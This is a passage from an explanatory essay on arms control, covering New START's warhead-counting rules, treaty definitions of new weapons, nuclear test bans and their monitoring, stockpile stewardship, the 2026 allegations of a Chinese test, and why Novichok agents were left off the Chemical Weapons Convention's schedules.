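This regime was much stronger than SALT II's, but its bomber rules deliberately undercounted warheads. The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although each could carry up to twenty. The first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind counted as eight each, although each could carry up to sixteen. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, counted as one. The treaty did not cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, and each government merely declared that it would deploy no more than 880 of the long-range ones. The limits also did not cover warheads in storage.

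START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. According to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Russian parliament required the United States to ratify a set of agreements about missile defence before the treaty could take effect. The United States never ratified them, so START II never took effect.

### New START: the actual load

By the time Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, the United States and Russia both had missiles that carried fewer warheads than their type could hold. Assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile would have counted warheads that were no longer deployed. New START instead counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), each side could have 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy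 bombers, and a combined total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

Woolf describes how inspections changed to fit the new count. Each side declared the number of warheads on every missile, and inspectors at a base could pick one missile and count what was on it. The host could still cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but had to cover each one separately so that inspectors could see how many there were. Every missile and bomber also had its own serial number, which inspectors could check against the shared database. START I had required such serial numbers only for mobile ICBMs.

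Each side could make ten of these visits a year, and eight more to places such as storage sites and test ranges. Ten missiles are far too few for estimating a total, but checking them could still reveal cheating because the choice was random and the host had little warning. If a country secretly overloaded one missile in ten, inspectors who checked ten at random over a year would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one overloaded missile. If it overloaded only one in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent, but the extra warheads would also matter much less.

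New START required the two countries to share less telemetry, from at most five launches a year. Russia had argued that the old obligation was unequal because it was testing new missiles while the United States was testing old ones. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, said the United States did not need the data to verify the treaty. New START had no limit on throw-weight, and the number of warheads on a test flight no longer determined how many warheads a missile was counted as carrying.

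Because New START counted the warheads actually loaded on each missile, empty places on a missile no longer counted. A country could take warheads off its missiles, store them and put them back after leaving the treaty. The treaty also did not limit short-range nuclear weapons, and it counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many the bomber could carry.

### One force under both counting rules

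Suppose a country has 100 missiles of a type that START I counts as carrying eight warheads each, but has put only three on each. It also has 20 bombers, each equipped to carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. If START I's rate for American bombers applies, the totals are as follows.

| | Missile warheads | Bomber warheads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the force can deliver as now equipped | 300 | 400 | 700 |
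| START I count | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| New START count | 300 | 20 | 320 |

START I's type rule overcounts missile warheads by 500, and its bomber rule undercounts the weapons the bombers could carry by 200, so its total is 300 too high. New START counts the missile warheads correctly but leaves out 380 of the 400 bomber weapons, so its total is less than half of what the force can deliver.

The gap between counted and actual weapons could be large. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* lists 44 nuclear-capable B-52 bombers and 16 B-2s in the US force when the treaty was signed. If each B-52 carried 20 cruise missiles and each B-2 carried 16 bombs, the 60 aircraft would carry 1,136 weapons, but New START would count them as 60.

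The rule is easier to defend than it looks from these figures. As Inside Defense reported, the United States no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers on alert, so a strict count of weapons loaded on aircraft would normally have been zero. The weapons were in storage, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that satellites could not count them there. Inspectors could have counted them only with access to the bunkers. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack on missile silos. Undercounting their weapons gave both countries a reason to rely more on bombers. The total of 1,550 therefore depended on a negotiated counting rule and did not measure how many warheads either side could deliver.

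### Agreed Statement D and weapons "based on other physical principles"

Some of these treaties tried to cover weapons that nobody had built yet. SALT II's definition of a MIRV described the computers and thrusters that aimed the warheads, and added any other devices that might do the same job in the future. Its definition of a heavy bomber included future aircraft that could perform the mission as well as existing bombers did. These clauses define a weapon by what it does, so a new design does not automatically escape them.

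The best-known attempt to provide for new kinds of weapon was in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, and it led to a long dispute. Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article III allowed a small number of these at fixed sites on land. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.

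The negotiators knew that lasers might one day substitute for interceptor missiles. In Agreed Statement D, the parties agreed that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement. The stated purpose was to uphold the obligation not to deploy systems except as Article III allowed. Under the interpretation that the United States first gave the Senate, a country could develop and test a laser at a fixed land site, but could not deploy it unless the parties amended the treaty. Article V prohibited even testing a laser in space.

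In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that included lasers and other weapons in orbit. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced that the treaty allowed development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. The argument came from the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, who read Article II as covering only the components it listed, so that Article V's ban on space-based systems applied only to interceptors, launchers and radars. He reasoned that the parties would not have needed Agreed Statement D if the treaty already covered future technology. Because the statement mentioned only deployment, he concluded that everything short of deployment was legal.

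Agreed Statement D was not redundant on the older reading, because it settled what would happen to fixed, land-based lasers, which Article V did not mention. Sofaer's reading also made the ban on space-based testing nearly useless, since it would have exempted the technologies that were most attractive in space. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the new interpretation. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating and ratification records and concluded in 1987 that the administration was wrong.

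The broad reading had little practical effect. Within days of McFarlane's announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the programme would stay within the narrow reading, and Congress later withheld money for tests that went beyond it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. But the episode revealed a weakness in the drafting of Agreed Statement D, which committed the parties to discuss new technology without stating plainly what they could do in the meantime. A government that wanted to test a new weapon could cite a clause meant to preserve a ban as evidence that the ban had never covered that weapon.

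### New types and new kinds of weapon under New START

New START automatically counted a new type of weapon, meaning a new model within a category the treaty already limited, such as a new ICBM, but not a new kind, meaning a strategic weapon outside those categories. START I had let the parties discuss in a joint commission how its rules applied to new kinds. Under Article V of New START, a party that believed a new kind was emerging could raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments handled questions about the treaty. The other party had to listen, but did not have to agree or delay deployment during the talks.

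The United States also wanted some freedom here. It was working on long-range missiles with conventional warheads that would glide through the atmosphere, and it stated during the negotiations that it would not regard future non-nuclear systems of this sort as new kinds of weapon if they did not otherwise meet the treaty's definitions.

In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons. Avangard is a glide vehicle that manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere towards its target after a rocket releases it at high speed. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, which is meant to give it almost unlimited range.

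New START covered the Avangard glide vehicle because Russia mounted it on the SS-19, an ICBM that the treaty already counted. Russia could have tried to argue that a missile whose payload glides for most of its flight no longer fits the definition of a ballistic missile, but it did not. Russian officials showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019, and the first missiles carrying it entered service the next month. Avangard was therefore an exception to Nelson's 2022 statement that Russia's "exotic" systems had not yet come under control.

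New START limited ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles, heavy bombers and their launchers, so its limits did not cover Poseidon, a torpedo-like drone, or Burevestnik, a ground-launched cruise missile. American officials wanted to discuss both as new kinds of strategic arms. Russian officials replied that the weapons had nothing to do with the treaty's categories and that including them would require an amendment. Because the procedure for new kinds of arms depended on consent, Russia's objection was enough to keep them out. The two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021 without changing its text. Russia announced successful tests of both weapons in October 2025, less than four months before the treaty expired.

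The gap was small compared with the one that MIRVs opened. While New START was in force, the United States and Russia each had well over a thousand deployed missile warheads, and neither Poseidon nor Burevestnik had added a significant number to the Russian total. But the same clause would have protected the United States no better if Russia had deployed hundreds of these weapons.

### The INF Treaty and armed drones

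A definition can also turn out to be too broad. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that sustains flight through aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path, and the ban covered those that delivered weapons. At the time, this was a reasonable description of a small jet-powered missile with a warhead.

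The United States began using armed Predator drones in 2001 and later added the larger Reaper. Both are unmanned and self-propelled, fly on wings, carry weapons and can travel more than 500 kilometres. Russia argued that they met the definition and were therefore illegal. The United States answered that a drone is not a missile, because it takes off from a runway, attacks by releasing weapons, and returns.

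SALT II's drafters foresaw part of this problem. Their definition of a cruise missile resembled the later one, but they exempted unarmed, pilotless vehicles that observers could tell apart from cruise missiles. They assumed that drones would be unarmed, so the exemption would not have settled the argument over the Reaper, which is armed.

Russia's argument was plausible on the treaty's literal wording but weak on its purpose. Governments had feared the INF missiles because some could strike command posts within minutes and others could fly low enough to evade radar. A slow, propeller-driven aircraft posed neither danger to a country with modern air defences. Russia was also developing its own armed drones. The dispute arose because the ban's wording covered a new technology that its drafters had not had in mind, rather than because of a gap in coverage. The parties never agreed on a clarification.

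Russia made two other complaints about definitions. The first concerned US missile defence tests, which used target rockets that flew at ranges the treaty banned. Washington replied that the treaty allowed such boosters for research. The second concerned a land-based version of the Mk 41 naval launcher, which the United States installed in Romania to fire defensive interceptors. Ships use the same family of launchers to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States said that the Romanian version lacked the equipment to do this and that nobody had tested it with a cruise missile on land. The second complaint was more serious militarily, because an observer outside the site could not easily confirm what the launcher could fire. In August 2019, about two weeks after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land, although the Pentagon said that the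 test system was different from the one in Romania.

The United States announced in 2014 that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly no farther than 480 kilometres. If the American account was right, the 9M729 was exactly the kind of weapon the treaty prohibited, and Russia was cheating. Nelson attributes the treaty's end to disputes over newer technologies, including missiles and drones. But the United States gave the 9M729 as its reason for leaving, and a better definition in the treaty would not have settled that accusation.

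### After New START

Verification under New START stopped well before the treaty expired in 2026. The two countries paused inspections, which let each side check the other's warheads, in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it would not allow inspections for the time being, and in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the treaty. It stopped sharing data on its forces and sending most notifications, and the United States responded by withholding its own. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits and give notice of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

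New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor. Those talks produced no agreement. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to prolong the limits and that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue under current conditions. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman complained at the end of September that talks on a replacement should already have begun, because they would take a long time.

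The Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called this useful but "woefully insufficient", and noted that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China.

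As of early December 2026, no treaty gives the United States and Russia the right to inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces or obliges them to exchange data on warhead numbers. The two countries again rely on national technical means, such as satellites, and New START's promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites has lapsed. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show whether either country is putting stored warheads back on its missiles. The Arms Control Association has urged both countries to promise not to do so.

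## Nuclear test bans and the move from explosions to simulation

SALT, START and New START limited how many nuclear weapons a country could deploy. Test bans aim to slow the improvement of the weapons by forbidding the explosions used to test them. An underground explosion shakes the earth and may leak radioactive gas, so other governments can often detect it from thousands of kilometres away. But explosions are only a proxy for weapons development, and since the 1990s the most experienced laboratories have done much of that work with computers and small experiments.

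### What designers learn from a test

In a thermonuclear weapon, chemical explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it starts a runaway fission reaction. The energy from this first stage, the primary, compresses and ignites a second stage, which usually supplies most of the explosive power, or yield. Both stages finish within a tiny fraction of a second, in conditions that no laboratory of the 1950s could reproduce. Designers could calculate the expected result, but only a test explosion could show whether the primary released enough energy to ignite the second stage. Instruments near the device measured the yield and the timing of each stage before the blast destroyed them.

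*China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP, describes several other purposes of nuclear testing. Tests can show whether a warhead might go off by accident if its missile crashes or burns, and how well satellites and re-entry vehicles survive the radiation from a nearby explosion. Pakistan and North Korea also used tests to send a message to other countries. The United States carried out 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992, and the Soviet Union 715. China had carried out only 45 by 1996, with poorer instruments.

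### Two bans that left room underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests could continue as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing country's territory (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*).

Washington and Moscow had been discussing a ban on all tests. Underground tests were the difficulty. Seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), by early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than seismological calculations, and inspections also created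 opportunities for espionage. The two sides still disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a treaty.

The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that on 2 July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections but stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban. The negotiators left out underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says this eliminated the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. They reached agreement after only 12 days. The treaty therefore banned only tests that other countries could detect without on-site inspections.

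The Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly benefited public health but did little to slow weapons design. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased afterwards. France and China did not sign.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By then designers wanted smaller warheads anyway, such as the 170-kiloton ones already in service on the Minuteman III, and laboratories could test larger weapons at reduced yield.

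The threshold also proved hard to verify. Seismologists estimate yield from an event's magnitude, which rises by roughly 0.75 units for each tenfold increase in yield but also depends on the rock at the test site. Suppose the hard rock at a Soviet site produces readings 0.4 units higher than the rock in Nevada would for the same yield. An analyst who applies the Nevada scale overestimates every Soviet yield by a factor of about 3.4 (10 to the power 0.4 / 0.75), so a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 500. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. In the meantime, by SWP's count, each side carried out about 300 more underground tests.

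### The comprehensive treaty and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 closed the exception for underground tests. Its first article forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The treaty has 188 signatures (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026), but it is still not in force because 44 named countries with nuclear capabilities must all ratify it first. Nine of them have no ratification in place (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026). Of these, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not.

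Most governments observe the ban anyway. Robert Floyd heads the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna preparing to implement the treaty. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), he counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty and fewer than a dozen announced ones in the thirty years since. The treaty did not cause all of this decline, since the Soviet Union had already stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992.

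The CTBTO already runs the treaty's International Monitoring System, whose design drew on two decades of work by an international Group of Scientific Experts. Of 337 planned facilities, 307 were certified and operating in February 2026. They use four technologies:

- Seismic stations record waves that travel through the ground.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations detect sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.
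- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so it tends to produce strong compressional waves and weak shear waves. An earthquake, in which blocks of rock slide past each other, usually produces stronger shear waves. Analysts can therefore use seismic data to locate an event and often to tell whether it was an explosion, but not whether the explosion was nuclear. Radioactive traces can confirm that it was, if any escape and the wind carries them to a monitoring station.

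SWP reports that the designers wanted the network to identify underground tests above one kiloton. It can now identify tests down to about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield. Seismometers register much smaller events, but analysts cannot reliably identify their causes. Analysts do better near old test sites, where they can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions.

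The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield below one kiloton by most estimates. Stations also detected radioactive xenon after the 2006 and 2013 tests, but not after the 2009 test. This is a good record, but the task was fairly easy because North Korea announced every test and nobody had to prove that it had broken a promise.

The treaty provides for consultations, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections in disputed cases. Inspectors could, for example, measure gravity and electrical resistance at the surface to look for underground cavities and damage. None of these procedures formally applies until the treaty enters into force. Kommersant reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in an inspection exercise in Namibia in November 2026.

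### Stockpile stewardship

Congress imposed a moratorium on American nuclear testing in 1992. The law allowed 15 more tests, but President Clinton chose not to carry them out. The laboratories then needed another way to confirm that aging warheads still worked, since their plutonium, explosives and plastics change over the decades. They developed stockpile stewardship, the practice of keeping nuclear weapons reliable through computer simulation and laboratory experiments instead of test explosions.

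Simulation work starts from the archive of past tests. Each record pairs a known design with measurements of its explosion, and nobody can add to the archive without another explosion.

Scientists check weapons codes, which are programs that simulate a warhead, against records of past nuclear tests. A code divides the warhead into small cells and calculates how pressure, temperature and radiation change in each cell from one instant to the next. Scientists run the code on an archived design and compare the predicted yield with the measured one. When the two differ, they look for the error in the code's physics, correct it, and check the new version against other tests.

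Simulating a warhead's explosion takes some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which the United States keeps at its Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. During the testing era, designers could save computing time by assuming that a warhead was symmetrical. A crack or corrosion breaks the symmetry, so scientists have to simulate the whole warhead in three dimensions to find out how the damage affects the explosion.

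The codes also need accurate data on how materials behave. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. SWP counts 34 of these experiments in Nevada since 1992 and says the United States plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade. Each one releases fission energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. Powerful X-ray machines at Los Alamos also take pictures of imploding mock-ups.

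Scientists use laser fusion to study the hotter, later part of the explosion. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers heat and crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until it reaches temperatures and pressures like those inside an exploding weapon. *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (Stone, 2026) reports that satellite images of what looks like a similar complex in Sichuan circulated in 2025. An American startup is building another kind of fusion facility in Albuquerque, where the government plans to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast.

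Each year the laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command review the results and certify the arsenal. The programme costs between $10 billion and $16 billion a year.

| Tool | Does the CTBT allow it? | What remote sensors can show |
|---|---|---|
| Archived test data | Yes | Nothing |
| Weapons codes | Yes | Nothing |
| Supercomputers | Yes | Perhaps a building and its power supply, but not the calculation |
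| Subcritical experiments | Yes | Construction and traffic at the site, but not whether the plutonium stayed subcritical |
| Laser fusion | Yes, because it involves no fission chain reaction | A large building, but not the experiments or their results |

Stewardship also made the treaty acceptable to the US government. When Clinton announced in August 1995 that the United States would seek a ban on tests of any size, he made a well-funded stewardship programme one of the conditions. Another was that the United States could leave the treaty if it could no longer certify a crucial type of weapon without testing. The negotiators therefore knew about the simulation work from the beginning, and the United States might not have supported the ban without it.

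The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999 despite this bargain. Opponents doubted that the arsenal would stay reliable and that anyone could verify the ban in Russia and China. The programme was young, and the National Ignition Facility was still under construction. Later experience has favoured the treaty's supporters on reliability. The Arms Control Association (2025) reports that US officials have determined they can maintain the arsenal without explosive tests.

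### Zero yield and very small tests

The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion but does not define the term. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the negotiating parties all understood it to mean an explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Diplomats call this the zero-yield standard.

In a chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons that cause, on average, k further fissions. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and a single fission leads to 1 / (1 − k) fissions in total, or ten at k = 0.9. At k = 1.1, the number of fissions grows by a tenth in every generation. After 100 generations it is nearly 14,000 times larger, and it keeps growing until the plutonium has expanded too far to sustain the reaction. The zero-yield standard allows experiments in which k stays below 1 and forbids those in which it rises above 1,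 even if the reaction stops so early that it releases less energy than the surrounding chemical explosives. Another country could not use a seismometer on its own territory to distinguish a forbidden test that small from a permitted one.

The drafters could have set the limit at a yield that the network can identify, but they wanted to avoid a loophole, and a limit of several hundred tonnes would have left a large one. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report, which found that tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help a country pursue improved weapon designs. Tests below 100 tonnes would be useful for safety and for simple low-yield devices. Experiments just above zero yield would help mainly with safety, some questions about the codes, and a few basic designs. The zero-yield rule therefore covers all the activity that matters, but outsiders cannot verify it at the lowest yields.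 SALT I had the opposite weakness. Its drafters chose to limit launchers because satellites could count them.

US compliance reports since 2019 have suggested that Russia and China have probably conducted tests that crossed the line. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) describes long-standing suspicions of such tests among all three countries. It also recommends expert talks on how each country understands its own moratorium, so they may agree less on the definition than Liang's account suggests.

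Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States would live at an "intolerable disadvantage" if its rivals ran small tests while it ran none (Washington Times, 2026). The National Academies' findings support this claim more for tests with yields of several hundred tonnes than for experiments that barely exceed the test-ban limit.

### Russia's withdrawal and the allegations against China

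In October 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT, although it remains a signatory. Russian officials presented this as a response to the United States' failure to ratify the treaty, and warned that Russia was ready to resume testing if the United States did.

On 30 October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had instructed the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests nuclear weapons. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon played down the announcement.

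On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, of concealing it, and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Yeaw later said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

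The same day, Floyd (2026) said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the organization's network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this in rejecting the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But the statement did not clear China, and a second one on 17 February made this plainer. Floyd (2026) said then that the network had registered two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

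Other analysts have not settled the question either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal with strong compressional waves, which could indicate an explosion. It warned that earthquakes can look similar when the data come mainly from one good station, and it neither confirmed nor refuted the allegation. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Stone that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the shaking. Rodgers and Bermudez studied satellite images of Lop Nur for the Center for Strategic and International Studies and concluded that the images neither support nor disprove the claim, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Accuses China of Cheating on Nuclear Test Ban*.

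SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but leans towards the American account, partly because Beijing has offered no convincing alternative. That is a weak reason, since Beijing could have other motives for secrecy about a military site. China has data that might help. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Stone that China's own seismometer network, largely closed to outsiders, surely recorded the events in more detail.

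The treaty's drafters foresaw disputes like this and provided for inspections, but neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty, and the inspections are not in force. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to the Nevada test site, but both countries declined. In October 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. Meanwhile, NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, announced that it had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests.

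As of October 2026, the United States had not resumed nuclear test explosions. Under a Clinton-era directive, it could carry out a simple test with few instruments in six to ten months. A fully instrumented test would take two to three years, and tests for a new weapon up to five. The United States could therefore use a quick test to send a political message well before its laboratories could learn much from testing.

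### Whether simulation defeats a test ban

Some critics of the CTBT said in 1996 that it would favour the countries that had already tested most. The Peace and Health Blog (2026) lists among the objections that the treaty locked in the level of development each nuclear power had reached. India refused to accept the text. Some critics go further and argue that simulation lets experienced countries keep improving their weapons beyond that level while the ban holds everyone else back.

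Recent American work gives this argument some support. In 2019 the United States began producing a low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead without a test explosion. It is now developing a new submarine warhead, and the Trump administration has lifted Obama-era restrictions on new warheads and capabilities. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, explains that fusion experiments help check both that old weapons still work and that new designs will have the desired effect. In some respects American designers now know more about their weapons than they did when they could test them with explosions. SWP notes that an explosion mainly shows that a weapon works, while X-ray and laser experiments help scientists understand why.

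Defenders of the ban reply that the codes are trustworthy only for designs close to those already tested. Suppose a laboratory's code reproduces the yield of each of 30 tests of one family of warheads to within 5 per cent. If engineers replace an ageing part with a slightly different one, 5 per cent is a reasonable guess at the code's error. If they design a warhead of a very different size and shape, they cannot estimate the error from past results. Even a small error could matter a great deal, because most of the yield is lost if the primary falls just short of the energy needed to ignite the second stage.

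American practice fits this account. The Energy Department has said that the nuclear components of the new submarine warhead will draw on designs that are already deployed or were previously tested. SWP reports that supporters of renewed testing also cite this dependence on old data, arguing that the United States cannot rely on computer methods alone while it modernises its arsenal because many of those methods still draw on Cold War results. If they are right, the ban still constrains the United States, even though it has the best simulations in the world.

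Test bans constrain countries more when they have run fewer tests. Julien de Troullioud de Lanversin, a nuclear engineer in Hong Kong, told Stone that China needs testing much more than the United States does. Cohen and Atwood report in *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test to push for a completely new nuclear arsenal* that American agencies connect the alleged 2020 test to a new generation of Chinese weapons. If the test took place, China risked exposure to get data its simulations could not supply. In September 2026, North Korea, which has only six tests to learn from, rejected another international call to stop testing.

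The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by improvement. An experienced country can keep its warheads reliable, make them safer and adjust their yields without a nuclear explosion, and a test ban doesn't limit the accuracy of the missiles that carry them. If the ban was meant to stop all of this, simulation has made it ineffective. But the evidence suggests that it still works as a way to stop countries from fielding very different nuclear designs or getting a first reliable thermonuclear weapon.

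Better simulation codes and fusion experiments may gradually let designers safely depart further from the archive of past tests. Outsiders cannot measure how far, and designers can only partly measure it, because the direct way to check a prediction about an untested warhead is to explode one. A government that wants a radically new design must therefore either break the testing moratorium or rely for its deterrent on a warhead it has never tested.

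This also explains why many experts think the United States would lose by resuming tests. Those interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow and use the opportunity to catch up. SWP agrees, because the United States already has the largest archive and the most advanced simulations, and China would have the most to gain from new data.

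## The Chemical Weapons Convention: nerve agents missing from the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans developing, making, stockpiling or using any poison as a weapon, including poisons its drafters had never heard of. The ban depends on the intended use of a chemical, which inspectors cannot detect the way sensors detect a nuclear test. The convention therefore also lists specific chemicals, and the lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit. In 2018 attackers in England used a nerve agent that was banned but not on the lists.

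### A broad ban and three lists

Article II treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include medicine, industry and protection against chemical attack. Under this rule, which diplomats call the general-purpose criterion, the same substance can be lawful in one setting and a weapon in another. For example, police may use the tear gas CS against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), samples from battlefields in Ukraine contained CS. The chlorine canisters used at Ypres in 1915 fell outside the rules of the time but would be illegal today, because the definition does not depend on how a poison reaches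 its victims.

*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes the three lists, called schedules, that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relies on to carry out the convention. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that also have small-scale peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses widely. All three also include ingredients for making chemical weapons.

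Members must declare sites that handle scheduled chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit them. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals. A state must describe any facility that makes them and report its planned work a year ahead. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total for research or medicine are exempt. Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must report only if they produce tens or hundreds of tonnes a year.

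The ban and the schedules therefore give different answers for the same chemical:

| Example | Chemical weapon? | On a schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin in a secret arsenal | Yes | Yes |
| Sarin that a declared laboratory uses to test gas masks | No | Yes |
| Chlorine at a waterworks | No | No |
| Chlorine in a bomb | Yes | No |
| The Salisbury nerve agent in a secret arsenal in 2018 | Yes | No |

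A state with an arsenal like the one in the last row was breaking the convention. It also had to declare the arsenal, because members must declare everything that Article II defines as a chemical weapon. But a state that hides a weapon will not declare it, and routine inspections follow the schedules. Work on an unlisted agent therefore gave inspectors no routine reason to visit a small laboratory.

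### Why governments left the Novichoks off the list

"Novichok", Russian for "newcomer", is a name for several families of nerve agents from a secret Soviet programme called Foliant. Former Soviet scientists say work on them began in the 1970s at Shikhany, the country's main centre for chemical weapons research. Russia has always denied researching or making them.

Western governments knew about the programme and the agents by the 1990s, but they did not try to add the agents to the convention's schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz give two reasons. A proposal would have shown Moscow how much Western intelligence had learned, which could have exposed its sources. It would also have alerted other governments and terrorists to a new class of nerve agent. Both problems arise because the schedules are public and adding a chemical requires describing it. The Novichoks were not on the schedules when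 the convention opened for signature in 1993. OPCW inspectors later supervised the destruction of all the chemical weapons that Russia had declared.

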